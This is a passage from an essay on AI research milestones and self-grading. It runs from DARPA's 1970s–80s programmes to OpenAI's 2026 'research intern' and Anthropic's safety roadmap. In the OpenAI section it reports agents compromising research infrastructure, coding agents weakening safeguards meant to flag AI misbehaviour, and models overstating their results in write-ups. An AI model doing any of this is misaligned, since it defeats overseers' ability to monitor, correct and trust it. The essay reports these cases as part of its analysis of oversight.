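DARPA nevertheless ended the programme in 1976 and dropped the second project. Nobody had agreed on the details of the tests, so researchers and DARPA's managers argued about whether Harpy had passed. The scores for Hearsay-II, Carnegie Mellon's other final system, show how much room there was for argument. Reddy reports semantic errors in 16 per cent of sentences with a simple grammar and 26 per cent with a more complex one, while *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, by Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, reports that 90 per cent of test sentences were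 interpreted correctly.

J. C. R. Licklider, who had run the computing office and sat on the advisory board, thought the programme had met its main objectives, "but that wasn't enough to save it". He thought it had failed to produce a device that was impressive to watch. DARPA's priorities had also changed under George Heilmeier, who became director in the mid-1970s, and the agency now wanted research with a definite military use. The programme's machine, which found documents for five people in a quiet room, had no such use.

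Other critics thought the specification had left out too much. Language Industry Monitor's *ARPA's Deep Pockets* (1993) cites the industry analyst William Meisel's remark that the most successful system had "virtually no linguistic capabilities". Harpy could match a sentence against its network, but it couldn't recognise a request phrased in a way the developers hadn't foreseen. The developers also had to tune it to each speaker. When they tried general settings on spoken digits, the error rate rose from 2 to 7 per cent. Reddy acknowledged that the method took a lot of memory and would be hard to extend beyond 10,000 words, the vocabulary Roberts had originally wanted.

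The specification allowed a restricted grammar and some tuning, so Harpy's developers hadn't cheated. The critics were really disagreeing with the people who wrote the specification. A project can fully meet a milestone and still disappoint a funder who cared about something the milestone left out.

DARPA resumed large-scale funding of speech research in 1984. This time its managers and the researchers agreed on the evaluation methods beforehand, and the agency held yearly tests with the National Bureau of Standards. Successful techniques spread quickly between groups, and companies such as IBM and AT&T took part. But researchers complained that the yearly tests encouraged them to "hug the shore" instead of trying risky ideas that would take longer.

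The programme's most valuable idea was Dragon's use of probabilities to work out which sounds and words were likely to follow one another. Harpy, the system that passed the test, kept Dragon's network but left out those probabilities. Later speech systems relied heavily on them, and James Baker, who had built Dragon, co-founded a company that in 1997 sold a dictation program with a 23,000-word vocabulary. A funder that in 1976 had supported only the approach that met the specification would have missed the one with better long-term prospects.

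### Strategic Computing, 1983 to 1993

DARPA returned to speech research as part of a much bigger programme. In October 1983 the agency published *Strategic Computing*, a plan for machine intelligence in defence, and committed $1 billion over ten years. Gizmodo's *DARPA Tried to Build Skynet in the 1980s* quotes its vision of "completely autonomous land, sea, and air vehicles".

The programme's leaders disagreed about whether to schedule products in advance. Robert Kahn, who now ran the computing office, wanted to improve basic technology such as chips, computer vision and speech, and let people find uses for it, because he thought research was too uncertain for anyone to name the products beforehand. Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, believed that Congress would not pay for a "technology base" without knowing what the armed forces would get and when. Roland and Shiman (2002), in *Strategic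 Computing*, the standard history of the programme, summarise Cooper's view as "there has to be a target date", with milestones along the way to show that the work was on course.

Cooper prevailed, and DARPA got its money. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment sided with Kahn, warning that the programme needed scientific breakthroughs, "neither the timing nor the nature of which can be predicted". The dates were partly negotiated. The Good Science Project, drawing on Roland and Shiman's interviews, describes how Clinton Kelly, the DARPA manager in charge of the applications, asked experienced vision researchers what a robot vehicle could do and by when. Kelly found their answers too cautious and added about 20 per cent. The researchers objected, and the two sides settled on something in between.

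DARPA chose one main application for each service.

| Application | Goal | Tests | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous land vehicle (Army) | Scout a battlefield without a driver, on trips of over 30 miles at up to almost 40 miles an hour | Passed road demonstrations in 1985 and 1986, reaching 20 km/h (12 miles an hour) | DARPA cancelled it in April 1988 |
| Pilot's associate (Air Force) | Advise a pilot in real time and obey spoken commands | Passed demonstrations in March 1988 and November 1989; in the first, it took 180 minutes to do 30 minutes' computing | The project faltered around 1991, before the system reached a cockpit |
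| Battle management (Navy) | Help commanders keep track of ships and plan operations | Ran on live data at Pearl Harbor from 1986 | The Navy put it to use, and some planning tasks went from 15 hours to as little as 90 minutes |

The vehicle is the clearest case of demonstrations shaping research. The aerospace company Martin Marietta won the contract, and in late 1984 DARPA brought the first demonstration forward by six months, to May 1985. The vehicle had to follow an empty road for about 1,000 metres. It covered the distance in about 1,000 seconds, a slow walking pace, steering by its camera for 85 per cent of the way and relying on earlier images for the rest. Six months later it passed a harder test with a sharp bend and a junction, after engineers added a laser scanner and a digital map of the track.

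Kelly invited reporters to some of the runs, and each success led to another demonstration. Martin Marietta might start preparing six months ahead, often soon after the previous test, and in one two-month period its engineers made 400 test runs. They had little time to work on the deeper problem that a change in the light or a new shadow could make the vehicle behave differently from one day to the next. For one demonstration they used obstacle-avoidance software that worked on the test road but not in a car park. This was training to the test, in the sense of the previous section, because the company already knew the road it would be tested on.

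In November 1987 a panel of DARPA officials and researchers reviewed the project. Takeo Kanade, a computer vision researcher at Carnegie Mellon, praised Martin Marietta's work but called the programme "too much demo-driven". He said the company was shopping for existing techniques to assemble for the next show when it should have been integrating new ones. DARPA quietly dropped the milestones and offered the vehicle to researchers as a test bed, but few wanted to use it. Keeping the vehicle running would have cost $3–4 million a year, and the Army had never asked for a robot scout. One officer complained that it would be an easy target because it was huge, slow and painted white.

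DARPA had meanwhile funded a cheaper alternative. Ronald Ohlander, who managed its vision research, suspected that a contractor with deadlines would avoid untested ideas. He gave Carnegie Mellon $1.2 million to build the first two NavLab vehicles. Its researchers had no yearly demonstration to pass, so they could try methods that looked accurate but ran very slowly, and wait for faster computers. In 1988 a graduate student, Dean Pomerleau, published a neural network that learned to steer from pictures of roads. By 1990 he was ready to take it onto the Pennsylvania Turnpike. In 1995 a later NavLab drove from Washington to San Diego, steering itself for 98 per cent of the distance.

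Milestones alone don't explain why NavLab did better than the other vehicle. NavLab's researchers also had a concrete goal and a real vehicle to test, but they had years more to work on it. Carnegie Mellon was also unusually good at combining separate pieces of research into a working machine. The absence of frequent public tests probably did help NavLab, because it left room for a method that nobody had planned for.

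The pilot's associate failed in another way, although it passed its demonstrations and the Air Force wanted it. In the first demonstration, it diagnosed a stuck fuel valve, revised a mission and advised the pilot on how to evade an attack. But it consisted of five expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists, and each had a separate goal, so they sometimes gave the pilot conflicting advice. Lockheed's engineers found a partial remedy, but the system still couldn't recognise certain manoeuvres or predict where they would leave the aircraft. Making the parts work together was harder than building them, a pattern Goertzel and Wigmore would recognise, and early demonstrations gave little warning of this difficulty.

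Battle management did best, partly because developers tested it where people would use it. The Navy set up a room near its Pacific headquarters and fed it the same data as the real command centre. Officers tried each version under operational conditions and told the developers what to change. By the time anyone had to decide whether to adopt the system, it was already installed and doing useful work. It also helped that planning naval operations was a narrower job than driving across unknown country.

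The programme's speech researchers did well too. DARPA had asked for a system that could understand 10,000 words in an office, and its managers never had to lower that goal. According to the defence website War on the Rocks, DARPA spent over $1 billion on the programme between 1983 and 1993. The agency dropped individual projects and moved money to other areas of computing, but it spent about as much as it had said it would.

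### Japan's Fifth Generation, 1982 to 1992

Congress was willing to fund Strategic Computing partly because of a plan published in Tokyo. In 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry presented its Fifth Generation Computer Systems project to an international conference. Garvey (2018), in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, gives the budget as $500 million over ten years and describes three phases, in which researchers were to develop components, then larger subsystems, and finally a complete prototype. The project was meant to produce new hardware and AI software for Japan in the 1990s, including computers that were easier to use in Japanese.

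The phases divided up the work and the budget. They had little in common with the 1971 speech specification, which set a single pass mark for everybody, so the project could move from one phase to the next on time without establishing whether its computers were becoming intelligent.

The project ran for its planned decade and ended in 1992. Its researchers built working prototypes of parallel computers, which split a problem among many processors, and wrote software that reasoned by formal logic. Companies didn't build an industry on these machines, and by 1992 ordinary computers had become much faster and cheaper. The researchers produced the kind of machine they had set out to design, but they came nowhere near the easy conversation between people and computers that the early publicity had suggested.

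Many Americans judged the project by a commercial goal that it never had. Edward Feigenbaum, a leading developer of expert systems, praised the project in an invited speech in Tokyo, then toured American computer science departments at his own expense to warn of the threat from Japan. In a 1983 book, Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck argued that Japan meant to become the dominant industrial power by controlling knowledge and computing. Garvey points out that the ministry had organised the project around basic research and had no plans for commercial products.

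The warning did persuade governments to fund AI. Garvey counts Strategic Computing among the responses, along with a consortium of 13 American companies, a British programme worth $500 million and a European one worth $1.5 billion over five years. Feigenbaum later said that the book "definitely helped sell" the DARPA programme. He had reason to credit his own influence, but the timing fits his claim. The Japanese plan may have led to more AI funding abroad than in Japan, years before anyone could know whether its researchers would succeed.

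### Did missed milestones cause the AI winters?

AI researchers call the periods when funding and interest collapsed "AI winters". According to the archived Wikipedia article *AI winter*, the term first appeared in 1984 as the topic of a debate at the field's main American conference, where Roger Schank and Marvin Minsky warned that enthusiasm for AI was out of control. Another archived version of the article dates the two main winters to 1974–80 and 1987–93, describes a cycle of hype, disappointment and cuts, and lists DARPA's frustration with the speech programme among the smaller episodes.

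Garvey gives a similar account in terms of broken promises, citing the roboticist Hans Moravec on the 1970s. Moravec recalled that researchers had promised DARPA far too much, felt they couldn't promise less in their next proposal, and so promised more. He said DARPA eventually decided to teach some of them a lesson and cut contracts worth $2 million a year "to almost nothing".

Moravec's account of the exaggeration is convincing, but the exaggerated claims were mostly loose promises in grant proposals, often about machines that would soon rival people. They had little in common with the speech specification, and the speech researchers lost their funding after producing a system that met it. The usual story has some support, because some DARPA managers sincerely believed Harpy had failed, and a disputed success may be no better than a failure for a researcher looking for money. But the dispute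 arose because DARPA hadn't settled the test procedure, and clearer milestones would have made it less likely.

DARPA also had reasons to change direction that were unrelated to deadlines. In 1969, during the Vietnam War, Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which restricted the Defense Department to basic research with a "direct and apparent" military use. Managers then had to justify AI projects by their military value. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a very sceptical report on AI for Britain's science funders. DARPA set up its own review soon afterwards and moved money out of robotics, though one American researcher, Saul Amarel, maintained that Lighthill's report "didn't affect this country". The National Research Council found that as Roberts tightened control, DARPA's funding for the three main university centres didn't fall much, while its demands for reports and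 tangible results grew. This finding fits Moravec's recollection if the cuts fell heavily on particular projects, but it is hard to call those cuts a general collapse.

The missed-milestone theory is more plausible for the late 1980s, because Strategic Computing's contractors did struggle to meet their goals, but the order of events doesn't fit it well. The commercial AI industry began to collapse in 1987, before DARPA cancelled the land vehicle in April 1988, and the pilot's associate was still passing demonstrations in 1989.

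A large part of that industry made Lisp machines, expensive computers designed to run Lisp, the programming language that most AI researchers used. Then general-purpose workstations from companies such as Sun Microsystems improved so quickly that customers had little reason to buy a specialised machine. The Lisp machine makers would have been in trouble even if contractors had met all of DARPA's milestones.

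Customers were also losing faith in expert systems. These were often "brittle", in the AI pioneer John McCarthy's word, meaning that a small change in knowledge or practice could make one useless. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, two long-standing critics of AI, wrote in 1986 that it was unfair to blame managers for failing to sell a product that didn't perform as promised. Broken promises therefore helped bring on the second AI winter, but the most important were sales claims to companies, which also had no agreed test.

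Federal funding doesn't show a sudden collapse when the milestones slipped. The National Research Council's figures, in millions of dollars, include Strategic Computing.

| | 1984 | 1986 | 1987 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All federal AI research | 105.6 | 252 | 257 | 274 |
| DARPA, basic AI research | 21.6 | 41 | 44 | 36 |
| DARPA, applied AI research | 56 | 138 | 135.5 | 151 |

In 1988, when DARPA cancelled the vehicle, its total spending on AI rose by about 4 per cent. The basic research part of that total fell by nearly a fifth, so university scientists could still have experienced an AI winter. DARPA had also planned most of that year's spending before the cancellation, and the table ends too early to show a delayed effect. Its budget for basic information science, which included some AI, did fall later, from $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996. By then the Cold War was over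 and the whole defence budget was under pressure, so it is hard to attribute the fall to the vehicle's slowness in 1987.

Missed milestones probably made AI projects easier to cancel when managers already wanted the money for something else. The vehicle project, for example, had an impatient panel, an indifferent Army and large running costs, and Kelly, its strongest supporter, left DARPA only days before the cancellation. This one case cannot show which of these was decisive. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of Roland and Shiman's history, suggests that many of the goals may have been premature. DARPA had estimated that the vehicle would need computers hundreds of times faster than those available when the project started, so it might have failed even with a better schedule, though in a more orderly way.

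Three programmes are too few to give a success rate, and they are famous partly because they attracted so much money and publicity. The only comparison with similar work done without published goals is NavLab, and it is imperfect. Harpy does show, however, that meeting milestones does not guarantee continued funding. The Navy's system suggests that it helps to have a customer who uses the results every day. The pilot's associate also had an eager customer, and it gave two successful demonstrations, but it never flew in service because the hardest part of the problem came after the milestones it had passed.

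## How have today's laboratories graded their own targets?

OpenAI and Anthropic set their own targets, do the work themselves and announce the results, whereas DARPA paid others to build its speech system and then argued with them about whether it had passed. When targets fell due in 2026, OpenAI graded itself on a capability, the AI "research intern", and Anthropic graded itself on a list of safety goals.

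### OpenAI's research intern

Sam Altman announced the intern goal in an October 2025 livestream and warned that OpenAI might fail to meet it. According to Engadget, he thought it plausible that the company would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. He gave few details. Neither phrase specifies a task, and the work of human interns ranges from tidying up data to writing papers.

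On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building a "research intern". It defined this as a system that can carry out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live (2026) objected to OpenAI grading its own target.

The objection is fair, but part of OpenAI's definition was public about six months before the company graded itself. Heaven (2026) reported in March, in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, that the intern would handle tasks that take a person a few days. Outsiders didn't know how many of those tasks the system had to complete, or how much help it could have.

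### What OpenAI measured

Much of OpenAI's evidence concerns how heavily its staff use agents, AI systems that work through a task in many steps. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and a researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. ("Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.) In total, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day of human work. Before June they had run for less time than people worked.

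OpenAI's figure of 3.1 measures how long its agents ran, not discoveries or better models, as Popular AI (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*. An agent that spends eight hours failing to fix a bug adds a full workday to the total. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, read too much into the figure by describing it as more than three days of research output for every human day.

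The spending figure has a similar problem because it rises whenever researchers switch to a more expensive model. By October, median spending had reached $2,400 a day, while running time averaged 5.7 workdays per researcher, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Since August, spending had roughly quadrupled, but running time had less than doubled. The comparison is rough because one figure is a median and the other an average, but they can't both be good measures of how much research the agents did.

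Some of the evidence relates more closely to an intern's daily work. Researchers at OpenAI were running more experiments each than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025, though they also had more computing power. They posted fewer questions in one of the main internal channels for technical help. One team stopped holding office hours for colleagues with broken experiments, because agents had become good at troubleshooting.

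OpenAI also estimated how often agents succeed. It had an AI agent classify past sessions by outcome, and grouped the tasks by how long each would have taken a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group needed at least one human intervention.

This doesn't refute OpenAI's claim, since most interns need help at least once a day. But the kind of help matters, and a count of interventions doesn't distinguish a quick approval from help that saved a failing session. OpenAI also excluded sessions with uncertain outcomes. If agents do worse on work that is hard to judge, which seems likely, the true success rates are lower than the published ones.

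### Did the evidence cover tasks of several days?

The longest tasks that OpenAI discusses in the text of its September announcement would take a person four to eight hours. Its definition includes tasks that would take a few days, but the text gives no success rate for those.

A follow-up in November gave more detail about the shorter tasks. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports how often agents succeeded without human intervention.

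| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI had updated its method for this comparison, and it warned that some of the improvement could come from researchers learning which jobs to delegate to agents. Success also varied widely with the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded unaided in 79 per cent of cases when they monitored training runs for problems, but in only 25 per cent when they wrote the code that runs finished models.

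The October figures allow a rough guess about longer tasks. When task length rose from about three hours to about six, the success rate fell by a quarter, from 46 to 35 per cent. If every further doubling reduces the rate by another quarter, agents would finish about 20 per cent of three-day tasks unaided. But if a three-day task is more like four six-hour tasks in a row, all of which must succeed, they would finish about 1.5 per cent. The gap between these guesses is a good reason to measure the rate directly.

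OpenAI could claim success at either rate, because its definition sets no minimum. A system that completes one three-day task in 60 "can carry out" such tasks in a sense, but it would be too unreliable for most employers. OpenAI's figures support a more modest claim, that by the autumn of 2026 its agents could do many well-defined jobs of up to a day, often with some help. That is remarkable, given that its chief executive thought the company might miss the goal. OpenAI may well have had a system that deserved the name, but it hasn't published the figures that would show whether it did.

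The definition also leaves out conduct. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down the service it used for training and paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In October it reported that two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag AI misbehaviour. A human intern who did that would probably lose the job, but OpenAI's definition covers only whether the system can do the tasks.

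### Why open-ended research is a different standard

Outsiders have set AI systems a harder kind of problem. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, October 2026) describes a test in which two models, given thousands of dollars to spend on experiments, tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but didn't fully solve the problem. They already knew of the human method, so their scores are weaker evidence of an ability to invent.

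*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) gave agents two research questions that human researchers had studied but not yet published on. The agents did all the engineering, but those researchers rejected both results.

In a well-defined task, somebody has already chosen a worthwhile question and decided what would count as an answer. An agent doing open-ended research has to choose among ideas that will mostly fail, notice when an apparent improvement is only noise, and give up on an approach before the money runs out. Epoch's test falls between the two, because the agents knew how Epoch would measure success but had to work out how to achieve it. Agents can become excellent engineers without acquiring the judgement that open-ended research requires, and this seems roughly true of the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues.

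Both studies are therefore compatible with OpenAI having built an intern, but they are evidence against the conclusion that the automated researcher is nearly finished. The evidence is limited because Epoch tested only one method, Kirgis and colleagues tested only two questions, and the models that hadn't seen Epoch's method were older than GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI's researchers gave a mixed account of the agents in interviews for the November report, according to The Rundown AI. They criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop". They said people had come up with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. One had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas. If they are right about GPT-6.2, agents had begun to contribute to the part of research that the intern's definition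 leaves to people.

### What would make the March 2028 target checkable?

Descriptions of the automated researcher differ on how independent it will be. OpenAI wants a system that can work "under human supervision" to advance deep learning and alignment (making AI systems do what people intend). Kahn describes one that could set its own research questions, with less human input. Heaven reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, imagines "a whole research lab in a data center". In March 2028 OpenAI might have a system that fits the first description but falls far short of Pachocki's.

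The table compares what OpenAI supplied for the intern with what it could publish now about the researcher. The test and the numbers in the last column are invented.

| Part | Research intern, September 2026 | Automated researcher, March 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Well-defined tasks under human direction, some of them a few days long | Given a broad aim, the system chooses a question, designs and runs the experiments, and reports what it found, including failures |
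| Test | Sessions from OpenAI's daily work, classified by an AI agent | 12 problems on which outside teams have just finished work that they haven't published; the system gets the same computing budget as each team |
| Pass mark | None | On at least 6 problems, reviewers who don't know which report is whose rate the system's as highly as the team's |
| Date and probability | September 2026, "plausible" | 31 March 2028, with a percentage |
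| Grader | OpenAI | An outside organisation with no stake in OpenAI |
| Rule for revising | None stated | OpenAI may change the test until March 2027, in a dated note; after that a miss counts as a miss |

Testing on unpublished work avoids the problem that spoiled Epoch's test of the newer models, because a system can't have learned a method that nobody has released. It also makes the test cheaper, because the human teams have already done the work for their own purposes. The weakness is that OpenAI wants its automated researcher mainly to improve OpenAI's own models, and a system could be very good at that while doing badly on other people's problems. A grader with access to the company could add some internal projects and publish the two sets of results separately.

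OpenAI intends to keep tracking signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, but according to EconoTimes it gave no date for its next update. A yearly result on the same kind of problem would give outsiders some warning of success or failure before March 2028. The test would need to be hard enough to last until then. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the evaluation group METR's tests of public models, and its full title adds that these abilities "are getting harder to measure".

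### Superalignment, a four-year goal that lasted ten months

OpenAI had announced a goal involving an automated researcher once before, in *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023). It gave a new team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning AI much smarter than people. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human level and have it do much of the work.

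OpenAI promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then. It also accepted an unusual standard for success, which was that its evidence would have to convince other researchers in machine learning and safety. The standard was vague, but it left the verdict to people outside the company.

After Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work into other groups. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported the same month, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received the computing power OpenAI promised.

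OpenAI's four-year deadline doesn't arrive until July 2027, so strictly speaking the company hasn't missed it. But it has already abandoned the project, and anyone who waited for the deadline would have learned this three years late. If OpenAI had published the team's share of computing power every few months, outsiders could have checked the computing pledge and had a much earlier warning. In the first year of a long research project, the resources a company actually provides may be the only thing outsiders can check.

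OpenAI's 2023 plan was to build an automated alignment researcher first, and the company still has some of that hope for its 2028 target. It now argues that an automated AI researcher could also work on alignment, but admits that it doesn't yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely.

### Anthropic's change from commitments to public goals

Anthropic has published a more detailed record of its safety goals than OpenAI did for Superalignment, but it first withdrew a firmer promise. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable.

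Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. The policy argues that if Anthropic paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do. For example, security strong enough to stop most state-backed thieves moved to the industry list.

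Version 3.0 also created the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated public goals for security, safeguards against misuse, alignment and policy. Anthropic promises to report whether it meets them, and to try not to make a goal less ambitious simply because it couldn't achieve it. Missing a goal would not break a promise, though Anthropic accepts that it would reflect poorly on the company.

About six months before OpenAI celebrated its intern, Anthropic had stopped treating a rather similar capability as a trigger in its own policy. According to GovAI, the old policy required Anthropic to explain in detail how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level once a model could take over the whole job of a junior researcher working remotely for the company. Version 3.0 kept only a much higher threshold, a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into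 one. Full automation of the junior researcher's job is more demanding than OpenAI's definition of an intern, but Zvi reasonably asks for another threshold somewhere below the doubling of progress.

### How Anthropic graded the roadmap

Anthropic keeps a dated log of changes to its roadmap and an archive of earlier goals. Six goals ended between April and October 2026, one of them after its date changed. Anthropic graded the goals itself, and Zvi lists the original due dates of several.

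| Result | Goal | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Met early | Find weaknesses in its own safeguards better than outsiders can (due 1 January 2027) | Anthropic announced success on 19 October 2026 |
| Met | Launch "moonshot" security projects | It had started two by 2 April |
| Met | Write an internal report on data retention | Leaders received it on 29 March |
| Met | Publish a roadmap for policymakers (due 1 July) | On 8 July it decided that its Advanced AI Framework fulfilled the goal |
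| Moved | Finish the first phase of the moonshot projects (due 15 May) | On 5 May it changed the date to 30 September |
| Broadly achieved, with a part left undone | The same phase, on the new date | On 19 October it reported two prototypes, but little work on physical security |
| Retired | Uphold Claude's Constitution, the document on how its models should behave (due 1 October) | On 19 October it withdrew the goal in its current form |

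The goal that Anthropic met early was also the one it had defined best. Anthropic had to show that its own red team, which attacks the company's safeguards to find weaknesses, could outperform the outsiders it pays to do the same. It built an automated attacker and tested it against three generations of the filters that block help with biological weapons. It compared the attacker's results with the best human submission on eight questions for each generation, making 24 comparisons. The attacker won 23 and tied one. It took one or two days, while the people took weeks or months.

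That is close to a proper milestone because it has a test, a human baseline and a date. Anthropic judged the contests itself, however, and they covered one kind of weapon. It promised a fuller account later. The result is still specific enough that critics know what evidence to request if they want to challenge it.

Two of the goals Anthropic met outright were to write an internal report and to start some projects, which are useful but hard to fail. The roadmap for policymakers was a bigger job, and whether Anthropic had met that goal depended on whether the document it had written counted as a roadmap.

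The two moonshot projects were more demanding. One explored how research would work on computers cut off from outside networks. The other sought a way to verify that an AI system's output comes from a particular model, so that nobody can secretly swap the model or tamper with it. When Anthropic moved the date in May, it said it wanted the same people to work on company-wide security improvements, which it thought would do more for safety. It had also become sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years.

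In October Anthropic reported a prototype of the isolated environment, built mostly to learn how much such security would reduce productivity. It had prioritized other work over the matching physical controls. The verification prototype was running on live systems, and a related measure had already caught one rare, harmless fault. Anthropic judged that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" of the isolation goal. The facts in the log fit that description, but they also fit "partly met, five months after the original date", which an independent grader might have written instead.

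The retired goal is harder to classify. Anthropic had kept its Constitution public and used it in testing models, but admitted that it hadn't challenged its own arguments about alignment as extensively as it had intended. It had also stopped a routine check of training data because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed. These may be good decisions, but they left the safety roadmap with no dated goal for alignment from 19 October. Alignment is arguably the most important of the four areas the roadmap covers. Anthropic promised to say more after thinking about which alignment goals are effective.

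Other entries in the log record small changes that can matter a great deal. In July Anthropic reworded its promise to update the public Constitution within 90 days of relevant internal changes. The 90 days now begin when it deploys a model trained on the new version, which may be considerably later than the internal change. Anthropic called this a clarification. It also corrected a typing error in a deadline, and in October it added physical security at data centres to another goal, due in July 2027.

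### Is the roadmap a forcing function?

Anthropic believes the old policy prompted departments across the company to act, and cites its safeguards against helping with biological and chemical weapons as an example. The red-teaming work may be another, since Anthropic finished it well before the deadline.

But the log also shows that Anthropic didn't always find public dates useful. In May it declined to set a new goal for data retention because it expected other internal processes to provide enough pressure. On the same day it postponed the moonshot work to free people for something it considered more urgent. Neither decision was obviously wrong, but they suggest that the roadmap affects Anthropic's work mainly when it fits the company's other priorities. Outsiders also can't tell which of the completed goals Anthropic would have reached without the roadmap.

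The log is easier to defend as a good record. It includes unfinished physical security, reduced work on alignment arguments and doubts about isolated networks, all of which a company interested only in appearances could have left out. Anyone can compare the May deadline with what happened in October. OpenAI provided no comparable record when it gave up on Superalignment.

Critics object that the record replaced earlier promises. Zvi argues that people relied on those promises when making important decisions, and that the new policy is a plan Anthropic can change at any time. The company can release a model without completing any of the roadmap's goals, so an outsider who doubts its judgement has little to rely on except trust.

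GovAI disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably. The old promise was weaker than it looked because it let Anthropic out if competitors didn't adopt similar protections. It also tempted Anthropic to find that a model hadn't crossed a threshold, since crossing one would mean expensive security or a halt. GovAI prefers honest goals to commitments the company won't keep, but it warns that Anthropic is still "grading its own homework".

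The best defence of soft goals is the argument about incentives. A company can more easily admit that it missed one, so its reports may be more candid. The drawback is that missing a soft goal doesn't trigger any further action. Under the old policy, a lack of security measures could in principle have delayed a model. When Anthropic left physical controls unfinished in 2026, it reported this in one sentence and continued its work.

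Delay matters more here than in most schedules because Anthropic thinks AI could automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. It expects to have completed most of its goals by then, but its largest security goal isn't due until 1 July 2027 and requires only "a strong majority" of a list of improvements. Anthropic could therefore meet that deadline and still be six months too late for the improvements to serve their purpose.

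### Bringing in outside graders

Anthropic could keep a severe consequence and still get an honest grade if somebody else did the grading. In May, METR (2026) reviewed what the company's February Risk Report concluded about automated research and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Part of the evidence was a survey of people using the model. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and how Anthropic had framed them, and noted that people are poor at estimating such effects. The same doubt applies to OpenAI's November survey, which asked 101 people what they would give up to keep their agents.

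Anthropic has also given outsiders more power. In April, according to its list of policy changes, it let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments.

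The consulting company Accenture will also place evaluators inside Anthropic. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that embedded evaluators can verify whether a company keeps its safety commitments. They could grade the roadmap in the same way. But each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, and Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. This large joint investment puts Accenture in an awkward position as a grader, even if it holds no shares in Anthropic.

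Anthropic estimated with its own index that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February, but the index relied partly on Claude's ratings. In an independent assessment published in November, METR instead examined how fast Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks. The Rundown AI reports that METR estimated the pace at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8, and thought that help from AI probably explained most of the increase.

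That number has a different baseline from the doubling in Anthropic's policy, although the two look very close. METR compared the company with its own past on one kind of task, while the policy's threshold is based on AI progress from 2018 to 2024. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed that threshold under the policy. METR also had no controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative. Readers can now rely on METR's judgement as well as the company's, but they still can't check most of the reasoning.

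The roadmap's next dated goal is about this problem. Anthropic intends to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments can support embedded evaluators, including who should pay them, what they should see and how to protect their independence. On 24 November the log still had no entry later than 19 October. For another goal, due on 15 January 2027, Anthropic will either publish a proposal on policies to control the pace of AI development or explain why it decided not to, so it can miss that goal only by publishing nothing.

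## Do investors tie money to AGI milestones?

OpenAI and Anthropic don't automatically lose money when they miss a target that they set and graded themselves. An investor could change that with a contract that makes each instalment depend on a result, as investors in young companies have done for decades. Microsoft's long-running agreement with OpenAI and Amazon's 2026 investment in the company are two large contracts that come close to applying this approach to AGI.

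### Why investors pay in instalments

Venture capitalists buy shares in young companies, many of which fail. They usually know less about a project than its founder. Because most of the money belongs to other people, the founder may also want to continue after the prospects have turned bad. An investor who pays in stages can look at the evidence before each payment and stop if it is unfavorable.

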